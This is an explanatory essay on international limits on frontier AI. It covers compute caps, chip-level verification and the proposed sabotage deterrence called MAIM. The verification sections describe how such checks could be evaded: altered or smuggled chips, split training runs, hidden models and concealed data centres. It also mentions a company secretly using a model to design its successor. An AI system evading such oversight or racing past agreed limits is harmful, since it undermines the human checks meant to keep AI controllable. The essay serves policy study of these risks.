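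A response of that size produces a race that stops before it reaches the bottom. Suppose every country has its own reasons to cut its rate by one point. Each then cuts another 0.7 points in response to the others, then 0.49, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.3 points.

If countries fully matched each other's tax cuts, the total cut would have no limit. Corporate tax revenue has not collapsed. It was about 3% of OECD countries' national income in 2000 and at least as much in the early 2020s, because profits grew and governments allowed fewer deductions.

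A powerful country that stays outside a common rule can weaken it for everyone. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinational companies. In 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from the main provisions of that agreement, after Republicans in Congress threatened retaliatory taxes.

There is less evidence of a race in environmental rules. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and three co-authors found little sign that strict rules had made American manufacturers less competitive, partly because compliance made up only about 2% of most manufacturers' costs. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor later found a clearer effect on the industries whose compliance costs rose fastest. For the 20 industries hit hardest between 1977 and 1986, the extra net imports caused by the rules amounted to more than half of the growth in trade with Canada and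 Mexico. In 2007, David Konisky found that American states do adjust their enforcement to match their competitors', but that they become stricter as well as more lenient.

If AI follows this pattern, a safety test that adds 2% to a developer's costs is unlikely to start a race to the bottom. A limit that keeps the developer from building its best product is a much larger burden, and these studies offer little evidence about burdens that large.

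### When strict rules spread

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect," the opposite of a race to the bottom. California set stricter rules on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep selling in such a large market. They then had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere, and other states adopted them. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for Americans supported stricter rules in Europe.

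The effect depends on a government's power to keep a product out of a market its makers need. It is stronger when making one version costs less than making two. The European Union has this power over AI companies, and a developer that has paid to test a model for Europe can use the results everywhere. But software is easier to vary than a car, and a developer can release a model in Europe later or with fewer features. It can also use a powerful model only inside the company, where rules on sales don't apply. The effect also doesn't constrain armies, because they don't need access to the European consumer market.

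A higher authority can also cancel the strict rule. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal approval that California needed for its plan to phase out new petrol cars.

### Five conditions for restraint

The table compares the two successes with the two failures.

| Condition | Ozone | US–Soviet nuclear limits | Biological weapons | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | A few large producers | Two main ones | Many possible ones | Nearly every country |
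| Visible breaches | Yes, after some years | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Shared interest in restraint | Strong | Strong on some points | Uncertain | Uneven |
| Affordable substitute | New chemicals | Underground tests | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Scarce in 1997 |
| Response that deters | Exposure and trade bans | Rival resumes tests or refuses new deals | Almost none | None |

Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, and different cases might have suggested other conditions. But the failures show that some conditions are not enough by themselves. Everybody could see that Canada had missed its target, and the Soviet Union had a substitute for germ weapons, yet neither kept to its limit.

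Only a few parties are important in AI for now. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and only a few, including Nvidia, design them. Pavel and colleagues, however, argued in 2023 that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear materials controllable, because computing power is widely available. Both views can be right, because thousands of organisations can train a useful model but few can afford to train the most powerful ones.

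A shared interest in restraint is harder to establish. If an uncontrollable AI would harm every country, they all gain from holding back together, but a country that expects to control its AI may prefer to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials who fear defeat might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere; a 10% risk is about 33,000 times higher.

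Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the ozone layer's. Suppose a limit costs a country 1% of its yearly output and prevents a disaster that would destroy a full year's output. The limit is worth it if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% will find the limit a good deal, while someone who thinks it is 0.01% will find it far too expensive. An economic analysis helped settle the dispute over CFCs inside the Reagan administration, but no analysis of AI could do that while estimates differ so much. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI comes closer, which would make a lead look more valuable just when limits became more urgent.

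Aguirre does offer a substitute, which he calls Tool AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would let companies build systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Narrow tools like this could provide many of the medical and scientific benefits people want. But an investor who hopes to automate whole companies, or a general who wants an advantage in every kind of weapon, would find them a poorer substitute.

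### How inspectors could check chips and data centres

AI development produces no fallout to measure, so most proposals for verification rely on the chips. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software and holds a secret key that nobody can copy. AI chips could use the same technology in several ways.

An inspector could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. The inspector's computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Timing replies from stations in several places can narrow down the location. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

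Chips could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. A licence could permit a fixed amount of computing, after which the chips stop until the regulator renews the licence. The hardware could also produce a signed record of the code, data and amount of computing that went into a model.

Governments could check such a limit without anyone reading a company's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a project's code inside the data centre and report only whether the project obeyed the rules. But both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

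Metering computing at the chip has an important advantage over regulating sales, because it covers models that a company keeps to itself. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hidden progress can undermine an agreement to go slowly. But a meter measures how much computing a company uses, which is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. A company could stay under the limit, find that its new model was unexpectedly good at AI research, and secretly use it to design the next one.

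Chips a country makes itself might lack the controls, as would chips that smugglers had altered. A thief who stole a finished model would need no training run. A developer might also split a large project into smaller ones. Aguirre would address this by counting all the computing that contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model that taught it, but inspectors would need honest records to connect the pieces.

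### Would a hard limit on computing power work?

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes two hard limits. No model could use more than 10²⁷ computing operations in training, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems liable for harm those systems cause, even without proof of negligence.

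The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit and encourage other countries to do the same. Within about a year, it would register large runs and require controls on chips. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members could get help with managing their AI, while export controls would keep the best chips from countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans put similar pressure on nonmembers.

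Aguirre estimates that 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit at the same speed per chip. The last column assumes that training becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, a rate Aguirre takes from research on image recognition.

| H100 chips | Time to use 10²⁷ operations | Time to train an equally capable model five years later |
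|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 1 day |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because it needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes. A cluster of 1,000 could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can ignore the smaller cluster today because it would take decades to reach the limit on training compute. After five years of such progress in training efficiency, it could take four months to train a model as capable as one trained at that limit today.

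Aguirre acknowledges this problem, and his proposed agency could lower the limit. If general models improved at the same rate as image recognition, the agency would have to cut the limit by 60% a year just to keep capability constant. After five years the limit would be about 10²⁵ operations, and many more companies would have to accept controls. General models may progress faster or slower than that, but a fixed limit on computing is likely to only delay more capable models.

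The starting level also needs revision. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because no model had used that much computation by March 2025. The largest models of late 2026 may have passed it, and making companies withdraw a product is harder than stopping them from building a bigger one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that governments would agree to a voluntary halt, because armies want the abilities that make AI dangerous. Aguirre answers that the United States and China must each decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. He concedes that the world has seldom prevented great powers from developing a technology they strongly wanted.

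### Could the threat of sabotage enforce a limit?

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose that states deter rivals from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to disable their AI projects. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

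They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival could control it, so the state would rather sabotage the project than wait. It could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. They argue that no government would start the dash if it knew this. They want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

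The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It also gives a state a selfish reason to accept inspectors, who could show a nervous rival that there was nothing to attack.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0 and suffering sabotage is worth −10. If *p* is the chance of successful sabotage, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 100 − 110*p*, on average. A state would therefore go ahead unless it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above about 91%.

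Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can target the riskiest methods, especially AI research that runs without people, and so push a rival towards safer ones. This would lower the chance of sabotage needed for deterrence. If a state that gave up the dash could keep other AI work worth 30, a 64% chance would be enough, but that is still high for a secret operation against a well-defended project.

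In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect cyberattacks to make bombing unnecessary. But defenders can repair computers, and a developer might keep backups in several places.

It is also unclear when a state should strike. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its AI is answering customers or designing a successor. Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguity can deter, much as the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would lead it to use nuclear weapons. They argue that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Mazarr expects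 progress to be so gradual and uneven that there would be no decisive moment, and fears that both governments would watch for one "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

The plan also depends on what China and the United States believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China would have little reason to risk an attack if its own AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that the plan also assumes American leaders would rather agree to slow AI development than fight a war with China. If they doubted that China would attack, they might continue as before.

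Past sabotage has delayed weapons programmes more reliably than it has deterred them. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced the machines and later enriched uranium to higher levels than before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme. In these cases stronger states attacked weaker ones, whereas the United States and China could each retaliate severely. In the chapter "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* warns that sabotage could grow into a catastrophic war because neither side would feel safe until the other had lost the ability to race or to attack.

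Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race for superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a good argument for the warnings and inspections but a weaker one for the threat of attack, since governments could agree to both measures without promising to attack each other.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States watch Chinese progress closely, keep up with it and make American society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. Neither plan would by itself limit how powerful AI becomes.

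Mazarr's plan includes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat heavy fortification as a sign that a state was preparing to race ahead in AI, and concealment would make Aguirre's limits harder to check. Inspectors who enforce a limit on computing need to know where every large cluster is. An air force planning to bomb those clusters needs the same information, so a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to keep their locations secret.
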